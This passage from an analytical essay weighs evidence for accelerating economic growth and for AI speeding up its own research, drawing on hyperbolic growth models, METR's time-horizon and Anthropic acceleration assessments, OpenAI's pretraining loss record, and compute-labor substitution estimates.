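In the first ten years, growth rises only from 4% to 5%, and ordinary ups and downs could easily hide that. If growth instead stayed at 4% for those ten years, the same calculation would again give 50 years, so the predicted date of infinite output would move one year later every year. A date calculated from today's growth rate means little until growth has started to rise at the predicted pace.

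The result also depends heavily on b. At 4% growth, a b of 1 leaves 25 years instead of 50, and a b of 0.1 leaves 250. Nobody can observe b directly, so researchers have to estimate it from a long history of growth.

### What Kremer, Hanson and Roodman found

Kremer gave the hyperbola an economic explanation. Inventing something costs the same however many people use it, and a larger population contains more potential inventors, so technology improves faster when there are more people. For most of history, when better technology raised incomes, the population grew until income per person fell back to its old level. Together these assumptions make the population's growth rate proportional to its size, so b is 1.

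Kremer's population figures run from 125,000 people in 1,000,000 BC to 5.3 billion in 1990, and they broadly fit this rule until growth leveled off in recent decades. Kremer doesn't propose a doomsday, but his simple model implies one. With b at 1 and the 2% annual growth of the 1960s, population would have become infinite about 50 years later, around 2010. The growth rate doesn't have to be exactly proportional to population for this to happen. If each invention adds a fixed amount to technology instead of a fixed percentage, b is about two thirds, and the curve still reaches infinity.

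The economist Robin Hanson divides the history of world output into a few separate eras, whereas Kremer sees one smooth curve. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998, revised 2000) extends DeLong's (1998) series for world output to two million years and fits it with three exponential modes (hunting, farming and industry). Each mode grows at its own constant rate. A new mode is at first too small to notice, but it grows faster than the old one and eventually overtakes it, and the growth rate of the whole economy jumps.

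In the 2000 version, each mode grew about a hundred times as fast as the one before and multiplied world output by a few hundred before the next took over. Hanson thought this weakly suggested that another mode might appear within a century. If an economy that doubles every 15 years sped up a hundredfold, it would double about every eight weeks. The history contains only two such changes, from hunting to farming and from farming to industry, so it's weak evidence for the timing or speed of a third.

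Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, adds a random shock at every moment to the hyperbolic equation above, so that an epidemic, for example, might delay the invention of the wheel by a thousand years. This lets him calculate a range of possible histories and see where the real one falls. Using estimates of world output back to 10,000 BC, he puts b at 0.55 (standard error 0.05). The median date at which output becomes infinite is 2047. The chance that output never becomes infinite is about 1 in 10^69, but that calculation assumes that the equation is right and will continue to apply, which is disputed.

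The world economy was already well below this curve when Roodman published it. Leaving out the random shocks, a hyperbola with b at 0.55 that reaches infinity in 28 years is growing at 1/(0.55 × 28), or about 6.5% a year. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, or only about 3.7% growth a year. To reach infinity in 2047, growth would have had to rise to about 9% by the end of 2026, and it has not come close.

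Roodman doubts that output will become infinite. He takes the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than it has seemed over the last two centuries. He thinks output might rise enormously, most plausibly because of AI, or collapse if growth destroys something it depends on. He also argues that acceleration is easier to explain than steady growth. In standard models, growth accelerates if extra output can increase every input, including technology. It is steady only if economists assume that some input, such as the labor force, grows at a fixed rate. But in the United States, population growth fell to a quarter of its former rate between the 1820s and the 2010s, while income per person kept rising at about the same pace. Roodman is right that this is a puzzle, but it is a poor reason to expect an explosion, because not knowing why growth has been steady gives us no way to predict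 which way it will change.

### Are the ancient figures good enough?

The researcher Ben Garfinkel argues in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) that estimates of population and output before modern times are too unreliable to show a steady rise in the growth rate. Growth clearly increased in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution. Over the long run, it might have risen smoothly, or it might have stayed low for thousands of years and jumped when people took up farming and again when they built factories.

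If the growth rate normally rises with the size of the economy, the steady growth of recent generations is an interruption that needs explaining. If the rate normally stays constant between rare jumps, steady growth is expected, and a larger economy is not in itself a reason to expect another jump.

The agreement among Kremer, Hanson and Roodman is also weaker evidence for acceleration than it looks, because Hanson built on DeLong's estimates, and most of DeLong's population figures up to 1850 are identical to Kremer's. Angus Maddison's estimates of income per person, which DeLong used, begin in 1820, so estimates of earlier world output rest on much more indirect reasoning.

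Even taken at face value, Kremer's figures do not follow a smooth hyperbola. Between 4000 BC and 1000 BC, the population rises from 7 million to 50 million, or about 0.07% a year. Between AD 1 and AD 800, it rises from 170 million to 220 million, or about 0.03% a year. With b at 1, the later population should have grown about ten times as fast, because it was about ten times as large, but it grew half as fast. Eight hundred years is a long time for the rule to fail, even if plagues, the fall of empires or errors in the figures could be to blame.

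Roodman reports that most of his observations fall between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the distribution his model predicted. This fit is suspiciously good, because only about one observation in five would fall in that range if the model had the size of the random shocks right. History may have been smoother than the model allows. The scholars who reconstructed it may also have drawn smooth lines across the gaps in their evidence, in which case the model partly fits their guesses.

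One good reply from defenders of hyperbolic growth is that early population growth was slow even if the estimates are very wrong. An increase from 4 million people in 10,000 BC to 170 million in AD 1 is about 0.04% a year. If the starting figure were ten times too high, the true rate would be about 0.06%. Growth since 1750 has always been at least six times that higher rate. However, this shows only that growth sped up at some point, which Garfinkel accepts.

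Data from the better-documented centuries support hyperbolic growth more strongly. In Kremer's figures, population growth rose gradually, from about 0.25% a year in the sixteenth century to 0.45% in the late eighteenth, 0.8% in the early twentieth and 2% in the 1960s. But a slow shift from farming to industry would produce much the same pattern, since the two would have coexisted for centuries.

The best reply compares separate regions, so it doesn't depend on ancient growth rates. When the sea rose at the end of the last ice age, it cut off the Americas, Australia and Tasmania from Eurasia and Africa. If more people produce more ideas, the largest region should have advanced fastest. Kremer finds that regions with larger initial populations did have faster growth in technology and population. There are only a handful of such regions, and the larger ones also had more kinds of plants and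 animals to domesticate, so this is suggestive evidence at best. Still, the pattern supports the mechanism, and a few jumps without any feedback would not explain the pattern.

Garfinkel makes the stronger argument about the shape of the curve. Growth was far slower in the distant past, and large populations in contact with each other probably invented more. But nobody can show that world output ever followed a smooth hyperbola, and the date at which a fitted curve reaches infinity is not a serious forecast.

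### Why the loop broke

Growth has not been hyperbolic since the 1960s, whatever shape the older record has. World population growth peaked at 2.3% in 1963, nearly three times the 2026 rate, according to Our World in Data. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) gives an 80% chance that population will peak this century, up from about 30% a decade earlier. World output has grown more slowly since the 1970s than it did in the 1960s. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, find that US productivity rises by similar amounts each year rather than similar percentages, so its growth rate tends to fall.

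The usual explanation is that richer people stopped having more children. In a fuller version of Kremer's model, population takes time to catch up with better technology, so income per person rises slowly. Once people are rich enough, further gains in income lead them to have fewer children, and higher output no longer leads to more inventors. *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* (Shendruk, 2026) notes that the global birth rate is now roughly half what it was in 1960, which is about the cut that von Foerster wanted. *Dr. Doom and the Housewife* (MacEachern, 2026) describes a letter found in von Foerster's papers from a housewife in Nova Scotia who had read about his forecast. She predicted, more accurately than his equation did, that overpopulation would soon end if women could have only the children they wanted.

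### What AI workers would change

The blogger Scott Alexander argues in *1960* (2019) that growth slowed when prosperity stopped leading to more people, and therefore more researchers, and that AI might restore the loop by turning money into researchers instead. Tom Davidson develops the economic argument in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021). If AI can do the work of researchers and other workers, then extra output can pay for more AI, which produces more ideas and raises output again, regardless of how many children people want. Unlike self-replicating capital with fixed technology, AI workers also improve technology, so the growth rate can keep rising.

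A common objection is that ideas get harder to find. Each further gain in productivity takes more research effort, so multiplying researchers might not be enough. Whether it is enough depends on how much of the economy can multiply along with them. In the earlier example, natural resources that nobody could multiply received 5% of income, so technology had to improve at 5% of the growth rate of output to keep growth steady. The same rule applies to any inputs that do not multiply as output grows. If such inputs receive a share f of income, technology must improve at a rate of f times g to keep output growing at a steady rate g.

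Suppose research effort grows as fast as output, and in the long run technology grows by r% for every 1% growth in research effort. Technology then grows at a rate of r times g. Growth speeds up if r is greater than f, because technology improves faster than steady growth requires, and slows down if r is smaller. Ideas can therefore get much harder to find without stopping the acceleration, as long as f is small.

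| Situation | Inputs that do not multiply with output | Their share of income, which r must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| Farming societies, where population follows output | Land | Up to about 0.33 |
| AI does research but no other work | Human workers and natural resources | About 0.7 |
| AI does all the work | Natural resources | About 0.05 |

The first figure is Kremer's generous estimate of the share that went to land. The second is based on the assumption that workers receive 65% of income. If only research were automated, the condition would be harder to meet than it was for farming societies, because ordinary production would still need human workers. Automating everything would make the condition much easier to meet.

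Davidson's argument assumes that the shares of income stay fixed, but as with natural resources, they may not. If people remained necessary for a few tasks that machines did badly, f might stay high even after AI had taken over most jobs. The argument is strong if AI can do nearly everything, but important exceptions would make it much weaker.

One could fairly suspect Davidson of rescuing a failed theory by adding a condition to it. The original hyperbola gave a date that has since passed. In the revised account, growth accelerates only once AI can replace most human workers, so the account gives no date and the slow growth of the past 50 years no longer counts against it. The revised account is therefore harder to refute, but it also makes predictions that the original did not.

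The most distinctive prediction is that growth should accelerate while the number of people stays level or falls. In the original account this could not last, because more output raised growth only by supporting more people. In Davidson's account, productivity growth should rise with the number of workers' worth of labor AI can supply, even if the population doesn't grow. That number depends on how much computing power runs the AI and how efficiently the AI uses it.

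Growth could also be much faster under the revised account. Human reproduction limited population growth to about 5% a year even under very generous assumptions. AI workers don't have this limit, because copying a trained model takes little time and the number of copies that can run depends on how fast factories can make chips. So growth could pass 30% a year without any change in how people live or how many children they have.

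Neither prediction can be tested until AI can do most paid work. After that, the account could be proved wrong fairly quickly. If AI workers kept multiplying for a decade and productivity grew no faster than before, then growth had not been held back because more output didn't lead to more people.

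## Where is acceleration visible, and is AI research speeding itself up?

An intelligence explosion should become visible first in AI software and the companies that develop it. Capital feedback should appear first in the industries that make machines and supply their power, such as chips, metals, machine tools and electricity. Hyperbolic growth should raise output and speed up the discovery of new ideas in every field at about the same time, and there is no reason to expect this in AI research before medicine or farming.

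In late 2026 the clearest acceleration is in AI software. That fits an intelligence explosion better than capital feedback or hyperbolic growth, but an ordinary technology boom also brings rapid progress in its leading industry. An intelligence explosion differs from such a boom because AI causes the progress and each gain makes the next one come sooner.

### When each gain speeds up the next

Suppose a company has a fixed stock of chips and AI does all its research. If the company's software efficiency, S, doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so research effort rises in proportion to S.

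Twice the effort doesn't bring twice the progress, because researchers duplicate each other's work and wait for each other's results. The exponent λ (lambda) measures this. If λ is 0.6, doubling the effort multiplies the pace of progress by 2^0.6, or about 1.52. Meanwhile the easy ideas run out. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly, and if β is 0.5, each doubling of S divides the pace by 2^0.5, or about 1.41. Putting the two effects together, the growth rate of S is proportional to

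S^λ × S^(−β) = S^(λ − β)

Progress therefore speeds up only if λ/β exceeds one. If the ratio is below one, progress slows down even though AI does all the research. In the table, the first doubling always takes six months.

| | λ = 0.6, β = 0.5 | λ = β | λ = 0.6, β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ/β | 1.2 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Each doubling, compared with the last | about 7% quicker | the same | about 23% slower |
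| Tenth doubling | 3.2 months | 6 months | 39 months |
| Ten doublings in all | 3.7 years | 5 years | 15 years |

The ratio λ/β is the same as r, the long-run response of technology to research effort, in the argument about AI workers and world output. There, r only had to exceed the share of income that went to inputs nobody could multiply. Here the company can multiply only its software, not its chips or other inputs, so r must exceed one.

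In the left-hand column, infinitely many doublings would fit into about seven and a half years, but the early speed-up is small. After five doublings, the next one takes 4.2 months instead of six. An outsider with noisy data could easily miss that.

It is just as easy to mistake a temporary speed-up for an explosion. The formula describes a company in which AI already does all the research, and before that point progress can speed up whatever the ratio is. Suppose AI tools suddenly multiply research effort by ten and then stop improving. With λ at 0.6, software progress jumps to about four times its old pace. But ideas keep getting harder to find, and with β at 0.9, progress is back to its old pace once software efficiency has risen about 4.6-fold.

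### Estimates of the ratio

Researchers can estimate λ/β from history without knowing λ and β separately. If research effort has to grow by 3% a year to keep technology improving by 1% a year, the ratio is one third. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020) found roughly that ratio for the American economy as a whole, and a ratio of about 5 for semiconductors. The number of transistors on a chip grew by about 35% a year for decades, while the research effort behind it had to grow by only about 7% a year.

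Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, make the same kind of comparison for AI software. They divide gains in efficiency by growth in the research effort that produced them, and conclude that the ratio is probably above one.

Semiconductors had a ratio far above one for half a century without exploding. Faster chips helped engineers design the next generation, but they didn't replace the engineers, so research effort grew only as fast as companies hired. A high ratio leads to an explosion only if the product can do the research. If AI reaches that point, the ratio for AI software will be the important one, but its estimate is much less certain than the estimate for chips, because the record is short and AI companies were also using far more compute for experiments every year. If that compute caused part of the progress, the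 ratio with a fixed stock of chips is lower than estimated, perhaps below one.

### How long a task can AI complete?

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, tracks their progress with a measure called the time horizon, which Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) introduced at METR. They timed skilled people on a large set of software and research tasks, then had AI models try the same tasks. A model's time horizon is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

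In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put the best public models at up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, and found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. From 2019 through 2025, horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year, which is less than fourfold annual growth, according to Cotra (2026) in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

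The individual figures are rough. Cotra, who works at METR, notes that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours in early 2026, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The set had few very long tasks at the time, and METR had often guessed how long a person would need instead of timing one. The November update added longer tasks, which helps with the first problem.

Horizons might accelerate even if AI improved at a steady pace. Suppose a model has a 5% chance in each hour of work of making a mistake it can't recover from. Its horizon is about 13.5 hours, since 0.95 multiplied by itself 13.5 times is about one half. Cutting the hourly risk to 2.5% raises the horizon to about 27 hours. Another cut of the same size would remove the risk and make the horizon infinite. An upward bend in the curve could therefore mean only that models have learned to notice and correct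 their mistakes. That would still make them far more useful for research, but it would not prove that AI research was speeding itself up.

The tasks also leave out much of what researchers do. METR tested models on some tasks that require judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, Kinniment and colleagues find improvement on tasks that are hard to score.

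Work inside AI companies is messier still. OpenAI reported in November that its agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help. They handled 79% of checks on training runs but failed three quarters of the complex coding tasks for inference (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares such internal figures with horizons that others have extrapolated from benchmark scores. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's.

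Naam's comparison is a good reason not to read "27 hours" as a day or two of work in any job. It is a weaker argument against acceleration, because a benchmark can overstate what models can do and still track how fast they improve. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations implied. If that continues, the benchmark trend is a poor guide to progress in research.

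### A sharp break in pretraining

Pretraining is the stage in which a language model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a huge body of text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the usual score, called the loss. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over all tokens, so lower is better. A model that always gave the right token a 50% chance would have a loss of 0.69, and one that always gave it a 60% chance would have a loss of 0.51.

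In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how poorly a model predicts text. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that progress at this kind of prediction underlies most other advances in AI. OpenAI tested 13 models since GPT-3.5 on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of their training. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fit two straight lines to the results. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. On those lines, loss fell more in six months at the new rate than in the previous three years.

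This is striking because loss normally gets harder to reduce as it falls. But the handful of models after February is too few to show much about how long the new rate will last, and the size of the break may depend on how OpenAI measured it. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that OpenAI switched to a larger vocabulary of tokens with GPT-4o and may not have corrected for it. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so the switch could have hidden some earlier progress and made the break look sharper than it was. The test sample was also small. Toby Ord suspects the shape of the graph is an artifact, though the blog doubts it.

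If the break is real, it may have an ordinary cause. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. The company's president described the model it finished around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI could then apply this backlog of improvements together, using chips it already had. This explains the timing well without AI systems contributing to the research. Once OpenAI has used up the backlog, loss should go back to falling slowly. If loss keeps falling at the new rate through 2027 and 2028, the backlog can't be the whole explanation.

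Raschka would like to see the same graph with training compute on the horizontal axis. That would help because a company can reduce loss by using more compute or by using it better, and only the second is a rise in software efficiency. OpenAI's graph has dates on that axis, so it can't separate the two.

Loss is also only a partial measure of capability. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, publishes Anthropic's loss curve but stresses that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models practice tasks and training reinforces their successes. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. So research could speed up without any change in loss.

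The reverse seems to have happened in 2026. The break in loss does not appear in either of two indexes that combine many capability tests, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR tentatively suggests that this is because models differ in how much they gain from writing out a long answer, while loss measures one token at a time. Until somebody tests that explanation, the loss record is weak evidence that OpenAI's models are improving seven times as fast in ways that matter for research. Pachocki expects AI to bring a burst of advances in pretraining as early as 2027, so the main effect of automated researchers would come after the break.

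### Is AI causing the speedup at Anthropic?

The most direct evidence comes from Anthropic, where METR staff spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026. They examined internal data on benchmarks, compute, hiring and AI use, and held about fifteen interviews. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the details could help other developers go faster.

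The main public measurement is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that combines many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that since October 2025 the score has risen 1.9 times as fast as it did from March 2024 until then, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give values from 1.1 to 2.9. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, and said that 1.3 or 3 times would not have been surprising.

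The apparent acceleration is much harder to explain as a one-time jump once Anthropic's unreleased models are included, because they continue along the steeper line. The public models alone would fit a single step up with the release of Claude Mythos, followed by progress at the old rate, as Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that this means AI was making progress about 1.7 times as fast. In forecasts they had published less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model gave a speedup that large less than a 4% chance. They now expect AI that can replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. The surprise is a good reason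 to distrust their old model but a weaker reason to trust the new date, because it depends on METR's 80% figure, which is a guess based partly on non-public evidence.

Doubling the pace of overall progress takes a much larger speedup in research. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works backward from a doubling to the software speedup it would require. Suppose software and training compute have each contributed half of the growth in capability. If compute keeps growing at its old pace, software has to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. If software contributed more than half, about 2.5 times is enough. Because some of the acceleration may have other causes, Cotra uses a range of two to three.

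Better software comes from researchers and the compute they use to test ideas. If the two matter equally, progress is proportional to the square root of each. With no extra compute for experiments, tripling the rate of software improvement then takes nine times as much research labor, and doubling it takes four times as much. Faster progress also makes ideas get harder to find more quickly, so the necessary increase in labor keeps growing. Cotra's rough estimate of that increase for late 2026 is tenfold.

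Anthropic staff similarly said in informal Slack polls that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, on average. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that METR treated these polls as very loose evidence. That caution is justified because in a randomized METR experiment in early 2025, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them about 20% faster, when the tools had actually made them 19% slower. The tools have improved enormously since then, but that doesn't make people better at judging how much the tools help.

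### Other explanations for the same acceleration

*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that a pseudonymous blogger began in 2024, contains the best alternative to METR's reading. When OpenAI introduced reasoning models in 2024, its models' capability scores began to rise about twice as fast. The scores of Anthropic's models sped up by about the same amount, but not until late 2025. If large-scale training in reasoning caused the first acceleration, it might also have caused the second. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's acceleration, because they weren't good enough in 2024.

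One of METR's own results fits this idea. When the analysis includes models from every developer, the acceleration falls from 1.9 times to 1.4 times, as one would expect if other companies had already sped up before October 2025. METR offers two other explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models are. Epoch AI also found that progress on three of four capability measures sped up when reasoning models arrived, with the gains concentrated in programming and mathematics.

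The reasoning explanation implies that the slope changes once and then stays constant, while a feedback loop implies that it keeps getting steeper. A year of data after the break isn't enough to distinguish the two, especially when estimates of the new slope range from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old one.

More compute for experiments may also explain the acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it, but labs also use chips to run experiments. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that once AI made researchers faster, Anthropic had a strong reason to give them more chips to test their extra ideas. After accounting for those chips, the paper attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI. On this view, AI may still have started the process, since nobody would want the extra chips without the extra ideas. But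 the formula assumes a fixed stock of chips, so it does not describe a loop that needs more chips at every turn.

One researcher METR interviewed thought hiring was probably the biggest factor, and METR believes causes other than AI played a large role in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much was due to AI.

Crossing Anthropic's own threshold for "dramatic acceleration" wouldn't show whether an intelligence explosion is under way. As Cotra describes it, Anthropic will have crossed the threshold when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that models from July 2026 had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Both thresholds are sensible for a safety policy, because progress at double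 speed leaves less time for testing. But a company could cross them with λ/β at 0.67, which leads to a slowdown, or at 1.2, which leads to an explosion.

OpenAI's evidence concerns its researchers' activity more than their results. *Research acceleration* (2026), from September, shows them writing more code and running more experiments with AI agents. The company warns that overall progress probably won't keep up with these measures, since research has many other bottlenecks. Its staff still choose the priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up a system. A second OpenAI study with the same main title, *Research acceleration* (2026), from November, adds a capability index for the company's own models, which is closer to a measure of overall progress.

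As of late 2026, AI is almost certainly speeding up AI research. Reports from staff at both companies, the companies' internal records and METR's judgment all support this, though they differ on the size of the effect. There is fairly good evidence that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled, weaker evidence that AI caused most of that increase, and hardly any evidence yet that each round of improvement is making the next one faster.

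### What would show that the loop has closed

In the cleanest test, a company could give several research teams the same compute and the same goal, such as reaching a certain loss with as little training compute as possible, and randomly assign some teams its newest models and the others models from a year before. The difference in efficiency between the two groups would show the contribution of a year's progress in AI, with hiring, chips and old ideas held equal. The teams would have to work for months, because a tool that doubles the experiments run in a week may not double the useful discoveries made in a year.

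One such experiment would measure AI's contribution today. To find out whether the loop speeds itself up, the company would have to repeat the experiment with each generation of models and compare the results with how hard the next improvement had become. In terms of the formula, AI has to add to research effort faster than ideas become harder to find. Lifland and colleagues consider a scenario in which AI sped up progress by a factor of 1.2 in May 2026 and 1.7 in November. If controlled experiments showed a similar rise with each generation, that would be strong evidence of an explosion.

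No company has published anything like this, and a frontier laboratory would be reluctant to give half its teams outdated tools while competing with other laboratories. An easier check is to compare the timing of progress with the dates when new models arrived. METR recorded when each model became available to most Anthropic employees, which can be long before its public release. If AI is causing the acceleration, progress should pick up some months after a strong model arrives inside the company, and it should pick up most in the kinds of research where staff use the model heavily. If progress picks up before the model arrives, something else is responsible.

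The most useful figure for an outsider would be software efficiency adjusted for inputs, which means reporting how long each doubling of efficiency took alongside the growth in research staff and in chips for experiments over the same period. If doublings kept getting shorter while staff and chips grew no faster than before, that would be hard to explain without AI. But with λ/β at 1.2, each doubling is only about 7% quicker than the last. If measurements of doubling time were off by 20% either way, the speedup would take several doublings to notice.

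### Software first, or broad automation?

Some economists think that people looking for an explosion inside AI companies are looking in the wrong place. In *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), written at Epoch AI, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue that AI will transform the economy mainly by doing ordinary work. Both later helped found Mechanize, which builds training environments for AI with the aim of automating work throughout the economy, so they have a commercial interest in this view, although they held it before they started the company.

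Part of their argument is that AI that could do half of all paid work would free far more resources than AI that could do only research. Rich countries spend roughly 3% of output on research and development, whereas workers as a whole receive about 65%. Research may be worth more than it costs, since everyone can use a discovery, but new ideas have also needed investment, skilled workers and time to spread before they raised output. According to Trammell and Korinek, whether automated research alone speeds up growth depends partly on whether many AI researchers can work in parallel without hindering each other.

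Erdil and Barnett also doubt that AI could automate research and little else. Researchers plan projects, handle equipment, persuade colleagues and notice when a result looks wrong. An AI that could do all of this could do most other jobs too, so broad automation should be well under way by the time research is fully automated.

The version of the argument most relevant to an intelligence explosion concerns data. A program can learn chess by playing millions of games against itself, because the rules determine who won. No such rules determine whether a company chose the right products three years ago, or whether a manager handled a dispute well. AI may have to learn such things by doing the work in real firms and seeing what happens. If so, even a laboratory full of brilliant AI researchers would have to wait for data from the rest of the economy, and progress could go no faster than businesses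 adopted AI.

Evidence from 2026 supports much of this. Epoch AI's measures show that models have improved fastest on tasks where a computer can check the answer. METR's staff found no use for the evaluations that models designed. The acceleration at Anthropic is also on well-specified tasks.

But AI research may be unusually easy to learn without outside data, because much of it is writing code, running experiments and checking whether a metric improves, all of which a company can do on its own computers. It isn't yet known whether an AI trained only on such work can also learn which experiments are worth running. If it can, AI research could accelerate well before ordinary work does. Otherwise, people will remain the bottleneck in choosing directions, faster experiments will bring smaller and smaller gains, and an explosion would require broad automation first.

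So far the order of events favors the software-first view, because progress sped up inside AI companies before AI had taken over most ordinary jobs. But a speedup in coding and model training is also consistent with Erdil and Barnett's view. Strong evidence against it would be AI that chose good research directions using only what it had learned inside the laboratory.

### Chips, energy and robots

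The clearest recent acceleration in productivity growth is in software rather than machine-building. Machine-building industries should show one too if capital were reproducing itself or new ideas were coming faster everywhere. Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026), in *Is Software Eating the World?*, report that software producers make up only about 6% of the American economy outside farming but contributed more than 40% of the acceleration in total factor productivity growth after 2017. That acceleration began years before AI could do research, so AI research can't have started it.

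Their framework also explains why software could grow faster than the rest of the economy. AI lowers the cost of making more AI, which benefits the companies that make it immediately. Other firms have to reorganize their work before cheaper AI helps them much. We would therefore expect software to take an early lead whether AI is causing an intelligence explosion or is an ordinary technology that takes time to spread.

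In chips, rents for older H100s have risen, which points to strong demand more than to a jump in productivity, though high demand could hide some improvement in how factories work. The capital share in electronics has stayed flat, which doesn't support capital feedback either.

Robots and energy show no comparable break so far. The six-year doubling of the robot stock can be explained without a feedback loop. So could a surge in power station construction, unless the human work needed for each station was falling.

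A break from the trend in chip research would be especially informative because we have a long record to compare it with. The research effort needed to sustain progress has risen by about 7% a year for decades. If AI did the design work, the human effort behind each doubling of chip performance should fall, and the doublings should come sooner. If human effort fell but the doublings came no sooner, AI would have replaced chip designers without speeding up the technology.

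## Does rising compute spending drive the acceleration?

Data for 2026 make it unlikely that higher spending on chips fully explains why AI capability has recently begun to improve faster. AI companies buy more chips every quarter, but the computing power of newly sold chips has grown at about the same rate since 2024. Changes in which chips companies buy and how they use them could still account for part of the acceleration.

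### What each account predicts

Under capital feedback, companies use AI earnings to buy chips for the next models. Progress follows spending after a delay for building data centers and training models, so it should slow after spending slows. In a software-driven intelligence explosion, progress should continue through a slowdown in spending, because AI systems that are better at research can run on chips that companies already own.

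In the hyperbolic-growth account, compute is one more input that accumulates as output grows. If that account is right, compute, output and ideas will speed up together, so a rise in compute spending alone is weak evidence for it. In an ordinary boom, spending grows faster than earnings for some years, then falls when investors lose patience.

Capital feedback and an intelligence explosion look much alike while spending and software are both growing quickly. They differ when compute is scarce, and the outcome then depends on whether good researchers can make up for the shortage of chips.

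### Can researchers make up for missing chips?

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates how easily research labor, human or AI, can replace compute for experiments. Researchers who design experiments well may need fewer of them, but a clever idea may be worth little until someone has run an expensive test of it.

Their model combines research compute K and research labor L into a single quantity, research effort F:

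F = (γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Here γ (gamma) is the weight of compute, between 0 and 1, and σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution between compute and labor. The table shows how much research effort rises when labor multiplies and compute stays fixed, assuming both have equal weight.

| Research labor | Effort if σ = 0.5 | Effort if σ = 1 | Effort if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
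| 10 times as much | 1.8 times | 3.2 times | 4.3 times |
| 100 times as much | 1.98 times | 10 times | 30 times |
| 1,000 times as much | just under 2 times | 32 times | 266 times |

If σ is 0.5, even an unlimited supply of brilliant AI researchers could at most double research effort, but there is no such limit if σ is 1 or higher.

The condition for an explosion on a fixed stock of chips depends on how easily labor can substitute for compute in research. If the two are gross substitutes, λ/β still only has to exceed one. If their elasticity of substitution is exactly one, λ/β is multiplied by labor's weight, so the condition becomes (1 − γ)λ/β > 1. With equal weights on compute and labor, a λ/β of 1.2 gives 0.6, and progress slows down. If they are gross complements, an explosion would require ideas to get easier to find over time. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible, because human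 researchers could then set off an explosion without help from AI.

### Why the same data give opposite answers

Whitfill and Wu collected 27 company-years of figures from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, covering 2014 to 2024. Over that decade, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and companies used far more of it per employee. The estimated elasticity of substitution is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which means that when wages double relative to the price of compute, companies use about six times as much compute per employee. On this evidence, compute and labor are strong substitutes.

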